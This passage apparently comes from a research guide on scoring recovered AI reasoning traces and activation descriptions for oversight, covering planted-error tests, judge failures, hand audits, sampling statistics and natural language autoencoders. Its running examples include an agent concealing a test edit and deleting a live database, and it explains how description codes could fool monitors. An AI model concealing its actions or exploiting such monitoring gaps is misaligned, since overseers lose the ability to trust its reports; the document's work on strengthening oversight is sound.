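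Missing steps were harder for the judges to detect. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges' average completeness score was still around 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The judges did not have the original solution, so their task was harder than comparing a recovery with its reference.

Giving a judge a reference answer helps it catch errors, but can also make it too strict. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 2,400 altered versions of correct answers, 516 of which had only harmless changes. Without a reference, GPT-4 Turbo left its score unchanged for 54% of the factual errors. With the correct answer as a reference, it gave a perfect score to only 11% of them. Llama-3-70B gave a perfect score to only 1% of the factual errors, but also to only 13% of the harmless changes, compared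 with 63% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Ranking accuracy can also look much better than detection. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to plant one error in a news summary with the smallest possible edit, which produced 889 minimal pairs. The table covers the 693 pairs for which workers had to plant an assigned type of error. Its AUC column compares correct and faulty summaries across all articles.

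| Metric | Ranked the original above its edited copy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore (how probable a language model finds the summary, given the article) | 91.9% | 60.1 |
| QAFactEval (questions answered from both texts) | 84.0% | 71.5 |
| BERTScore | 81.4% | 55.0 |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 55.9 |
| BLEU | 66.1% | 50.6 |

BARTScore nearly always dropped when an error was added to a summary, but its scores varied so much between articles that no cutoff could separate good summaries from bad ones. An overseer has no error-free copy for comparison, so the second column is the better guide. DEMETR's accuracy figures for translation metrics correspond to the first column.

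The overall figures also average over large differences between error types. SummaC ranked 75.8% of pairs correctly when the edit named a wrong person or thing from the article, but only 46.9% when it left a pronoun or similar reference pointing to the wrong thing. BLEU ranked 87.0% correctly when the edit brought in a person or thing from outside the article, but only 39.7% when it changed what happened using information from the article. A wrong actor in a reasoning trace is usually someone the trace already mentions, so BLEU's good result on outside names is of little use for catching that error.

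### Why agreement with human ratings is not enough

Researchers usually validate a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings of quality. Suppose people rank 100 recoveries and put the five that reverse the agent's intention at the bottom. A metric that puts those five at the top, and ranks the other 95 exactly as the people did, has a rank correlation of 0.71, which is higher than many published metrics achieve. The rarer an error is, the less it affects the correlation, but a good oversight test is mostly about detecting rare errors.

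*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight metrics for CT reports against rewording, planted errors and expert ratings, and a metric that did well on one test often did poorly on another. RadGraph's score fell by 0.40 when a report contained several planted errors, as it should, but harmless rewording also changed it by anything from −42% to +69%. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 even with several errors. CRG, which checks which findings are present, barely reacted to rewording but correlated negatively with the experts' ratings. GREEN did well on all three tests, and its correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.70. A small language model did the rewording and no one checked its work independently, so some of the "harmless" versions may have changed the report's meaning.

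### Grading answers by the number of errors

Some tests plant several errors in a text and check whether the score falls as errors are added. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) sets out five conditions for a factuality metric. Its scores should lie between those of an unrelated summary and a correct one, fall as errors increase, do so for every error type and every subject area, and agree with human judgment. The researchers planted one to three errors in reference summaries of news and dialogue.

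ROUGE-L failed badly. On one-sentence news summaries, its average score rose from 9.42 to 9.55 as the number of errors not involving names went from one to three. BERTScore passed, with a correlation of −1.00 between the number of errors and the average score. But that correlation is based on three averages, and even a tiny drop gives a perfect correlation if it is steady. The average BERTScore fell only from 83.76 for the correct summaries to about 83.2 for those with three errors.

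Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, extended this approach to the evaluators that developers now use for longer answers. They took 100 questions people had typed into Google and had a language model paraphrase each correct answer (level A0). The model then ranked the facts in the answer by importance and changed more of them at each of four further levels, until only about 20% were intact at A4. Three kinds of evaluator scored the 500 answers:

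- Six open models acted as judges, with the correct answer as a reference. Their agreement with the intended order, measured as the strength of Kendall's τ, was 0.70 to 0.86.
- RAGAS, a widely used program that splits both answers into claims and matches them, reached 0.95 with GPT-4o-mini.
- A cheaper variant, in which an open model splits the answers and an entailment model compares the claims, reached 0.94 to 0.96.

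Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that claim-based pipelines track factual errors better than model judges do. This supports claim-level matching, but the test favors that method because each error level changes more of the facts, and a pipeline's score is roughly the share of facts left unchanged.

A score that falls evenly with each changed fact is not desirable for a safety verdict. One published example answers the question of which country the United States won its independence from. Level A1 moves the Declaration of Independence from July to August, and the next two levels change the year and turn the federal holiday into an unofficial event. A4 is the first level to change the answer, replacing British rule with Spanish rule. An evaluator that follows the intended order perfectly therefore deducts points three times before the answer becomes wrong.

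The experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper, and stronger judges are now available. Gharsallah and colleagues also did not test whether the evaluators penalize changes that preserve the facts, which they name as the next step.

### One error type at a time in radiology

When a text contains several kinds of error, a low score doesn't show which of them the metric noticed. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, had GPT-4.1 plant one, two or three serious errors of a single type, either false findings or missing findings, in correct reports. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 sent implausible changes back for another attempt. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports still found six implausible.

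The judges found most of the false findings, but they all undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correlation between planted and reported errors was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones, depending on the prompt. This is more evidence that a general request to list errors is a poor way to find omissions.

Bologna and colleagues also compared the judges' error counts with radiologists' counts on a different set of reports with real errors. Most judges counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six, and too few in reports with more. A judge can therefore rank reports much as radiologists do and still miscount the errors in each one.

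### Judges that overrule the reference

Planting an error in the reference itself tests whether a judge follows the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade other answers against them. A judge that follows its instructions should accept an answer that matches the altered reference and reject the true one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the judges lost on science questions, where the effect was generally largest.

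| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the altered reference. Their accuracy hardly fell when the wrong reference agreed with their mistaken belief, so they could follow the procedure. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss with random references from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, apparently because the reasoning gave it more opportunity to argue from what it knew.

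Reference traces contain many thoughts that a judge might correct. In an earlier example, an agent deletes a live database, mistakenly believing it is a test copy. A judge like GPT-4o might mark an accurate recovery of this belief as wrong and accept one that says the agent knew the database was live. Zahraei and colleagues found that summarizers are prone to the same kind of correction, so a summarizer's error and a judge's error could easily coincide and go undetected. Odd thoughts may be at greater risk than ordinary mistakes, since random references caused larger losses than plausible ones.

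GPT-5's results suggest that strong recent models are much less prone to this. But the study covers only question answering, and a strange intention is different from a wrong fact. The test can easily include this case by using a reference that contains a false belief, a control that paraphrases the belief, and an edit that replaces it with the truth.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

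The main objection to all of these tests is that a metric may catch artificial errors but miss the ones that summarizers and decoders actually make. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score always depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and that natural, elicited and synthetic errors pose different problems. In an extreme example from *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), an embedding-based detector raised no false alarms on a benchmark whose false answers were taken from other questions and so were usually off topic. On a benchmark where ChatGPT had written fluent false answers, the detector flagged every correct answer too.

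It is doubtful that even the second set contains real hallucinations, although *The Semantic Illusion* calls them that. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, points out that ChatGPT was instructed to write those answers with false content, and argues that such instructions leave traces in the wording. A detector may learn to recognize these traces instead of the falsehood. To avoid them, Marín had a person answer, from memory, questions whose answers the person didn't know, and kept the true and false answers similar in length.

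Planted errors can be harder to detect than real ones. On the news summaries in *BUMP*, most AUC scores lay between 50 and 70, compared with 70 to 84 on a similar set of real machine-written summaries. A careful human edit changes only one detail, while a real faulty summary often has several problems. In Chopra and colleagues' translation tests, however, the planted errors were easier to detect.

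Failing a planted test seems more informative than passing one. In *GO FIGURE*, metrics whose scores rose with planted errors also behaved badly on real model errors. But FEQA, which checks a summary using questions about it, passed the planted test on one-sentence news summaries, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with the errors in 250 real ones, in the wrong direction. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) compared how planted damage and human ratings rank metrics. The two rankings correlated at above 0.9 for some question-answering data, but at 0.04 to 0.83 for summaries, depending on the model that planted the damage and the prompt.

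Human validation answers part of the objection. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked every planted error by hand and moved those that did not make the answer worse to the harmless set. Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare model-made and expert-made alterations blind, and the result was a tie for 82.5% of the altered answers. The evaluators agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.11), so the ties are weak evidence of equal quality. The comparison also did not test whether planted errors resemble natural ones, because the experts were planting errors too. For a reasoning trace, the most useful check is to have a person apply the verdict rule to the edited text and confirm that the verdict changes.

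The best source of realistic errors is the recovery method itself. A scorer can run the summarizer or decoder on traces with known content, find an error that changes the verdict, and pair that output with a copy in which only the error is corrected. For Fang and Marks's decoding that named Condoleezza Rice, the corrected copy would name Hillary Clinton and keep the awkward phrasing. Such errors take time to collect. If one recovery in a hundred contains one, someone has to check about 5,000 recoveries to find 50. Planted errors can supply the rare types, provided the scorer reports the two sets separately.

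Fixing telltale wording takes less work if one model paraphrases both the edited version and its control with the same prompt, so that any traces of the paraphrasing appear in both. The scorer then has to check the edited version again, because the paraphraser may have repaired the error. It also helps to test whether a simple classifier can distinguish the two sets using surface features such as length. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, a classifier given only title length, number of authors and year did 4.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common label, just under the 5 points that the benchmark treats as a usable shortcut. A low figure rules out only shortcuts based on the features tested, which for reasoning traces should include the number of negations. If every edit removes a "not" and no control does, a metric can get a perfect score by counting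 negations.

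## Auditing by hand

Planted errors can test whether a metric detects mistakes, but not how often a real summarizer or decoder makes them. To measure that, people have to read a sample of real recoveries and compare them with their references.

### The procedure

At least two auditors should read each sampled case independently. They need to know the safety question and the written verdict rule, and they should not have built the recovery method. Before they start, someone who has not seen the recoveries lists the decisive propositions in each reference trace.

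1. The auditor reads the recovered trace alone and records a verdict: "flag", "do not flag" or "cannot tell".
2. The auditor locks that verdict, reads the reference trace and records a new verdict from it.
3. For each decisive proposition, the auditor notes whether the recovery conveys, alters or omits it, and copies out the relevant passage.
4. The auditor lists any added claim that bears on a condition of the verdict.
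5. Once both auditors have finished, someone compares their labels.

The auditor reads the recovery before the reference because an overseer will have only the recovery. An auditor who already knows from the reference that the agent plans to hide its edit might read that plan into a vague sentence like "the agent finishes its report". The recovery could also influence how the auditor reads the reference, so a team with enough people should have someone else give the reference verdict.

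Auditors should not see the metric's score either. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) reports that one of the researchers checked automatic labels on 90 agent traces with the labels in view, and for 67 of them confirmed every label in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this procedure favors agreement. Such cues strongly affect model readers, at least. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which seven models received flawed physics solutions together with an answer certified as correct. When the certified answer was the solution's own wrong answer instead of the true one, the share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower. Hiding the score has no downside, even if people may be less suggestible than models.

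A small pilot can show which labels are worth collecting. Yeadon and colleagues had six people label 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step where it first went wrong. The researchers dropped a coherence rating because 92% of judgments had the same value. When the annotators discussed their labels, the largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and abandons it. Auditors of agent traces will face the same difficulty whenever an agent considers cheating, so the pilot should include such traces.

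When auditors disagree, a third person should decide from their labels and reasons without knowing whose they are. Yeadon and colleagues hid the source of each label when they combined annotations from physicists and models. The lead author decided the label for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The cases that matter most may therefore depend on one person's judgment, and an audit should report how many do.

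The way annotators' disagreements are settled can also favor the metric. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) settled 12 disagreements by siding with the annotator who matched the study's own label, which could raise its agreement figures by up to 12 in 500. Auditors should keep their original labels, because their agreement with each other has to be measured before disagreements are settled.

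### Measuring agreement

If verdict-changing errors are rare, two auditors can agree on nearly every trace just by rarely reporting an error. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two auditors read the same 100 recoveries (the numbers are invented):

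| | Auditor B: error | Auditor B: no error |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: error | 4 | 6 |
| Auditor A: no error | 6 | 84 |

The two auditors agree on 88 of 100 recoveries. Each reports an error in 10% of them, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. If errors were common, with both auditors reporting an error in 44 recoveries, neither in 44, and each alone in 6, they would still agree on 88%, but kappa would be 0.76.

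Adeniji and colleagues tested a detector that records whether an agent double-checked a tool's result. It matched the human label in 67 of 81 traces (83%), but kappa was only 0.29 because 75 of the traces contained no double-checking. Two annotators who could not see the automatic labels then read 40 randomly chosen traces, and their kappa with each other was also 0.29. The annotators could not agree on what counted as checking, so a better detector would not have solved the problem. After such a result, auditors need to clarify the question before they label more traces.

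Other statistics can give the same labels a higher score. Lopsided labels affect Gwet's AC1 less because it estimates chance agreement differently. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026), two annotators agreed on 85% of 995 judgments, which gave a kappa of 0.48 and an AC1 of 0.79. For the 100 recoveries above, AC1 is 0.85, although the auditors agreed on only 4 of the 16 errors that either of them reported. Publishing the four counts is best because readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar statistics for more than two auditors, and alpha can also handle missing labels and rating scales.

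### How well people judge

How well annotators agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) had two people judge whether 1,000 deliberately corrupted reasoning traces were still recognizable attempts at the problem, and they reached a kappa of 0.93. Screened annotators who labeled harmful behavior sentence by sentence for *HarmThoughts* (2026) reached 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in another, though on only 13 reasoning traces. Annotators using the FRANK typology of summary errors agreed less, especially on the type of error. These comparisons are rough because kappa also depends on how common each label is.

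Judging smaller units helps annotators agree. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of judging 120 long summaries. Three people either rated a whole summary or judged each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the clause judgments. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of stories, and from 14.0 to 7.8 on average across three sets of summaries. The whole-summary ratings of stories came from an earlier study, so differences between the annotators may explain part of the drop. Averaging many yes-or-no answers also evens out individual mistakes.

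Krishna and colleagues found that judging a random half of the clauses gave much the same ranking of summaries as judging every clause (Kendall's τ of 0.89). This shortcut is unsuitable for safety verdicts. In the running example, an auditor who checked three of the six propositions at random would check both P4 (the edit) and P6 (its concealment) only one time in five.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) offers a better way to save effort. The researchers wrote out the facts in each reference summary as atomic content units, and crowd workers only had to decide whether another summary contained each one. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 for crowd workers in two earlier collections. An audit can divide the work in the same way, with a specialist writing the decisive propositions once and trained readers looking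 for them. When annotators rated summaries without a reference summary, their ratings had almost no correlation with the fact-by-fact scores and mostly reflected general preferences, including one for longer summaries.

Untrained crowd workers can be nearly useless for this work. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* cites a study in which their ratings barely correlated with experts' ratings. Pagnoni and colleagues got much better results by requiring a score above 85% on a qualification test and continuing to test workers with planted errors. On a sample from 20 summaries, the majority label of three workers agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.86. Falke and colleagues had earlier reached 0.65 with three workers and no more than 0.74 even with more than nine, which suggests that adding workers is a poor substitute for training them.

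Experts make mistakes too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The experts got only 60.8% of the tests right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable AI checkers, one after another, though some of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again.

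The experts' answers before and after such a review show the limits of this help. On 22.4% of the test claims, a correct AI verdict led the expert to fix a mistake, and on 2.8%, a wrong verdict misled an expert who had been right. On another 11.2%, the expert and the AI were both wrong, and the expert never corrected the answer. Auditing recovered traces should be easier, because the auditor has the reference and doesn't have to search the scientific literature. The same approach could still work there, with a model pointing out possible errors after the auditors have recorded their own labels. Hidden tests are worth including in any audit, because two auditors can agree and both be wrong.

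*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives another reason not to treat agreement as accuracy. Its annotators generally agreed more when they saw only a short report of warning signs than when they also saw the transcript, and leaving out evidence can remove reasons to disagree.

### How people rate current models' summaries

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 1,820 sources ranged from Chinese novels to European Union law. Annotators saw all six summaries of a source in random order, without knowing who or what had written each one. Of 787 candidate annotators, 167 had passed a qualification test that required their ratings to track an expert's.

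The annotators ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On five-point scales, human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence. A recovered trace that reads well may therefore seem more accurate than it is, so auditors should judge accuracy separately from the writing. The average scores don't show how often a model makes a serious error, because a small difference could come from many trivial flaws or a few bad ones.

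Krippendorff's alpha for faithfulness was between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on the dataset, but the researchers calculated it after excluding annotators whose ratings correlated too weakly with the others'. Excluding these annotators raises agreement even if their ratings were correct. The study also did not include reasoning traces, and stronger models have come out since.

### How many traces to read

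If a share *p* of recoveries contains a verdict-changing error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen recoveries contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding no errors:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 traces, the bound is about 1%. To bring it down to 0.1%, auditors would have to read about 3,000 traces without finding an error. Each error they find raises the bound:

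| Errors found in 300 random traces | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The false-clear rate can still be high when the bound on all traces is 1%. If 5% of reference traces warrant a flag, a random sample of 300 contains only about 15 of them. Finding no false clears among those 15 rules out only false-clear rates above 18%. To lower that bound to 1%, auditors need about 300 traces that warrant a flag. They can read about 6,000 random traces to get them, or find them some other way.

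The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error and that the traces are independent. If auditors catch 80% of errors, finding none in 300 traces gives a bound of 1.25%. A hundred runs of one task may all fail for the same reason, so auditors should sample many tasks and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. Yeadon and colleagues did the equivalent with their physics questions, which had three solutions each.

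### Choosing traces with a metric

Random sampling spends most of the auditors' time on good recoveries. An automatic metric can pick out suspicious ones for them. Suppose 2% of 10,000 recoveries contain a verdict-changing error, and the metric flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged by the metric | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-changing error | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No such error | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
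| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

About a quarter of the flagged recoveries are bad (160 of 650), so an auditor who reads them finds an error in about one of every four, compared with one in fifty across all recoveries. Only 0.4% of the unflagged recoveries are bad (40 of 9,350), but those 40 make up a fifth of all the errors, and they may be of a kind that the metric cannot detect. Auditors who read only flagged recoveries would never see them.

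Two recent audits examined cases that a judge had passed. For *Hippo* (2026), annotators checked 200 runs of web agents, some of which a judge had flagged as successful only by luck. They disagreed or could not decide on six runs. Among the rest, they confirmed 86 of 94 flags and found three lucky successes in the 100 unflagged runs.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) had an expert check 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted, and five were wrong. The errors were all small changes, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, or a recommendation stated more strongly than in the guideline. Errors like these are easy to miss in a reasoning trace too. Claims that a second judge had disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. After correcting for the overrepresentation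 of disputed claims in the sample, the study estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

The correction is simple. Auditors take a random sample from each group, calculate its error rate, and weight the rates by the size of the groups. Suppose they find 50 errors in 200 flagged recoveries and 2 in 400 unflagged ones. Since 6.5% of all recoveries are flagged, the estimate is

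0.065 × 50/200 + 0.935 × 2/400 = 0.021

or 2.1%. Simply pooling the two samples would give 52/600, or 8.7%.

This works even if the metric is inaccurate, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, because the metric only sorts the cases into groups and the error rates come from the random samples. But how auditors divide their labels among the groups affects the accuracy of the estimate. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels and 2.5 when larger groups got more. The unflagged recoveries are by far the largest group here, so they need a substantial share of the labels even though auditors will find few errors there.

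### Correcting the metric's error rate

In the example, the metric flags 6.5% of recoveries, over three times the true error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators often report such raw rates without any correction or confidence interval. A hand-labeled sample makes it possible to correct them. If *s* is the share of bad recoveries that the metric flags and *a* the share of good ones, the flagged share *q* and the true error rate *θ* are related by

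*q* = *sθ* + *a*(1 − *θ*), so *θ* = (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

With the numbers above, *θ* = (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate *a*, which comes from the hand labels. If *a* were 0.04 instead of 0.05, the estimate would be 3.3%, and if it were 0.06, the estimate would be 0.7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes *prediction-powered inference*, which avoids estimating *s* and *a*. It subtracts the average gap between the metric's labels and the human labels from the metric's flag rate. Suppose the metric flags 39 recoveries in a random sample of 600, and auditors find errors in 12. The gap is 27/600, or 4.5 percentage points, so the corrected error rate is 6.5% − 4.5% = 2.0%.

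Both corrections are right on average, but for rare errors they can be less precise than using the hand labels alone. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the example, assuming 600 hand labels and far more recoveries scored by the metric.

| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sample flagged and unflagged recoveries separately (200 and 400) | ±0.7 |
| Count the errors in a random sample | ±1.1 |
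| Subtract the average gap | ±1.8 |
| Correct with *s* and *a* | ±2.4 |

The corrections do badly because the metric raises 490 false alarms for 160 real errors, and the hand labels have to correct for them. Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after having eight models judge one another's answers and calculating how many human labels each pairing would need to estimate accuracy. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of 56 pairings needed fewer labels than a direct audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. Newer versions of prediction-powered inference give an unhelpful metric less weight, but estimating that weight from few labels adds uncertainty.

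When verdict-changing errors are rare, a metric is more useful for choosing which recoveries to read than for estimating how many are bad. If evaluators use hand labels to correct the metric's estimate of the rate of bad recoveries, the labeled sample has to resemble the recoveries they apply the correction to. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* first found 91% agreement between its judge and a person on one set of tasks, but that figure came from 23 easy cases, and a larger sample did not reproduce it. Evaluators therefore need new hand labels for a new summarizer or a new kind of task.

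## Scoring when no written reference exists

Descriptions of activations and decodings of latent reasoning usually have no reference trace. An evaluator can instead test whether the recovered text contains enough information to rebuild the activation, or look for cases where the right answer comes from something other than a written trace.

### How natural language autoencoders work

The best-known method of the first kind is the NLA, which researchers at Anthropic presented in May 2026 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Its two models, the *verbalizer* that writes the description and the *reconstructor* that rebuilds the activation, both start as copies of the model under study. Training takes four steps:

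1. Run the target model on ordinary text and record its activation at one token and one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. For a *warm start*, have Claude Opus 4.5 read the text up to that token and list what a model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next words. Train the verbalizer to write such lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists.
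3. Have the verbalizer describe new activations and the reconstructor rebuild each activation from its description alone.
4. Reward the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and train the reconstructor on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start.

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

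FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

An NLA scores 0 if it does no better than guessing the mean activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically measured scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

This score doesn't depend on whether the text is true or readable. In early runs without a warm start, some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their FVE went up. The readable English comes from the warm start and the style penalty. In the warm start, the verbalizer learns to imitate guesses that Opus 4.5 made from the input text, without access to the activations.

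### Right in theme, wrong in specifics

Claims about the text the target model was reading are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and judge them. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a chronicle the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

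This pattern is awkward for safety verdicts because a description could be right that an agent is working on payment tests but wrong about who edits the test or whether the report will mention the edit.

The researchers also tried using the reconstructor to check claims, by deleting one at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims. Repetition was a more practical guide, since claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for themes and repeated claims, and confirm what they find by other methods.

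Claims about the model's own state are harder to check. One important use of NLAs is to detect *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens and had a model grader look for references to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader can recognize such references, but not that the descriptions are right about the model.

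The evidence for that comes from changing the conditions. References to an evaluation were more common in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and became less common when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, although several of those differences could have been noise. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal of being tested, the measure also moved in the expected direction.

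Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these checks do not show that the model holds a belief, because an internal state that represents artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would react the same way. The objection seems right, and it limits what an overseer can conclude from a description such as "this is a safety evaluation context". The measure can still show that the model represents one test as more artificial than another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend it only for such comparisons.

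### What the reconstruction score depends on

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on each claim, using a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. It measured the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect match. The descriptions scored 0.84 on this scale, which differs from FVE.

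Dingeto then made minimal pairs of descriptions by changing one specific claim at a time, and measured how much the score dropped. The drop was more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The share was 4.2% with a cutoff of 0.02 and 1.6% with a cutoff of 0.10. Paraphrasing a description lowered the score only a little, but masking its content words lowered it drastically. The score therefore seems to depend on the general subject and hardly at all on particular facts.

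The 2% is a lower bound because the method misses some claims that matter to the reconstruction. In a control where a topic was known to be present in the activation, the method recovered it only 28% of the time.

A claim that affects the reconstruction also need not be true. All four combinations can occur:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the reconstruction | Accurate and useful to the reconstructor | A code that the two models share |
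| Does not affect it | Accurate but earns no reward | Invented at no cost |

So the audit shows that for nearly all of the claims, a high reconstruction score is no evidence of whether the claim is true or false. It does not show that 98% of them were false.

Dingeto found shared codes in all five standard training runs on artificial texts, whose template determines which claims are true. In one scenario, the code used a detail that the model had not yet processed when the activation was recorded, so the wording could not have reported information the model had. Swapping in a reconstructor that had not trained with this verbalizer exposed the codes. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The swap is worth making whenever a second reconstructor is available.

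With the released NLA, the problem seems instead to have been that most of the details were missing from the activation. A *probe*, a simple model trained to read one kind of information from an activation, recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as it recovered the general subject. A verbalizer that has learned to write several detailed sentences about every activation will probably make up the missing details.

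Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that a probe can read selected content from its activations. The probe provides a check that doesn't depend on the description. On a very small model, Pythia-160M, the probe separated true from false claims with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The AUC was still 0.95 when an adversary edited descriptions to raise the reconstruction score while making false claims. But developers have to choose the content in advance, and no one has shown that the method works on a large model.

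### Why a perfect score would not be enough

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a description that readers will understand correctly. Let *V*(*h*) be the verbalizer's description of an activation *h*, and let *R* be the reconstructor. Take any one-to-one rule *σ* that replaces each text with another. Apply it to every description, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

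*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

The rebuilt activation and every score based on it stay the same. If *σ* swaps "The agent will mention the edit" with "The agent will not mention the edit", every human reader gets the agent's intention backwards, but the reconstruction score does not change.

The proof concerns only what a score can rule out, and in practice a warm start on plain English makes a consistent swap of meanings unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little sign of hidden codes, since paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. These checks would reveal a code that relies on exact wording but could miss one that swaps meanings consistently.

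High scores and false text occur together in practice. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which two other researchers gave an NLA a warm start on deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, nearly the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained NLA, but a model judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. Before the normal NLA trained on reconstruction, the judge had rated 21% of its claims as plausible.

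### Lineups of true and false accounts

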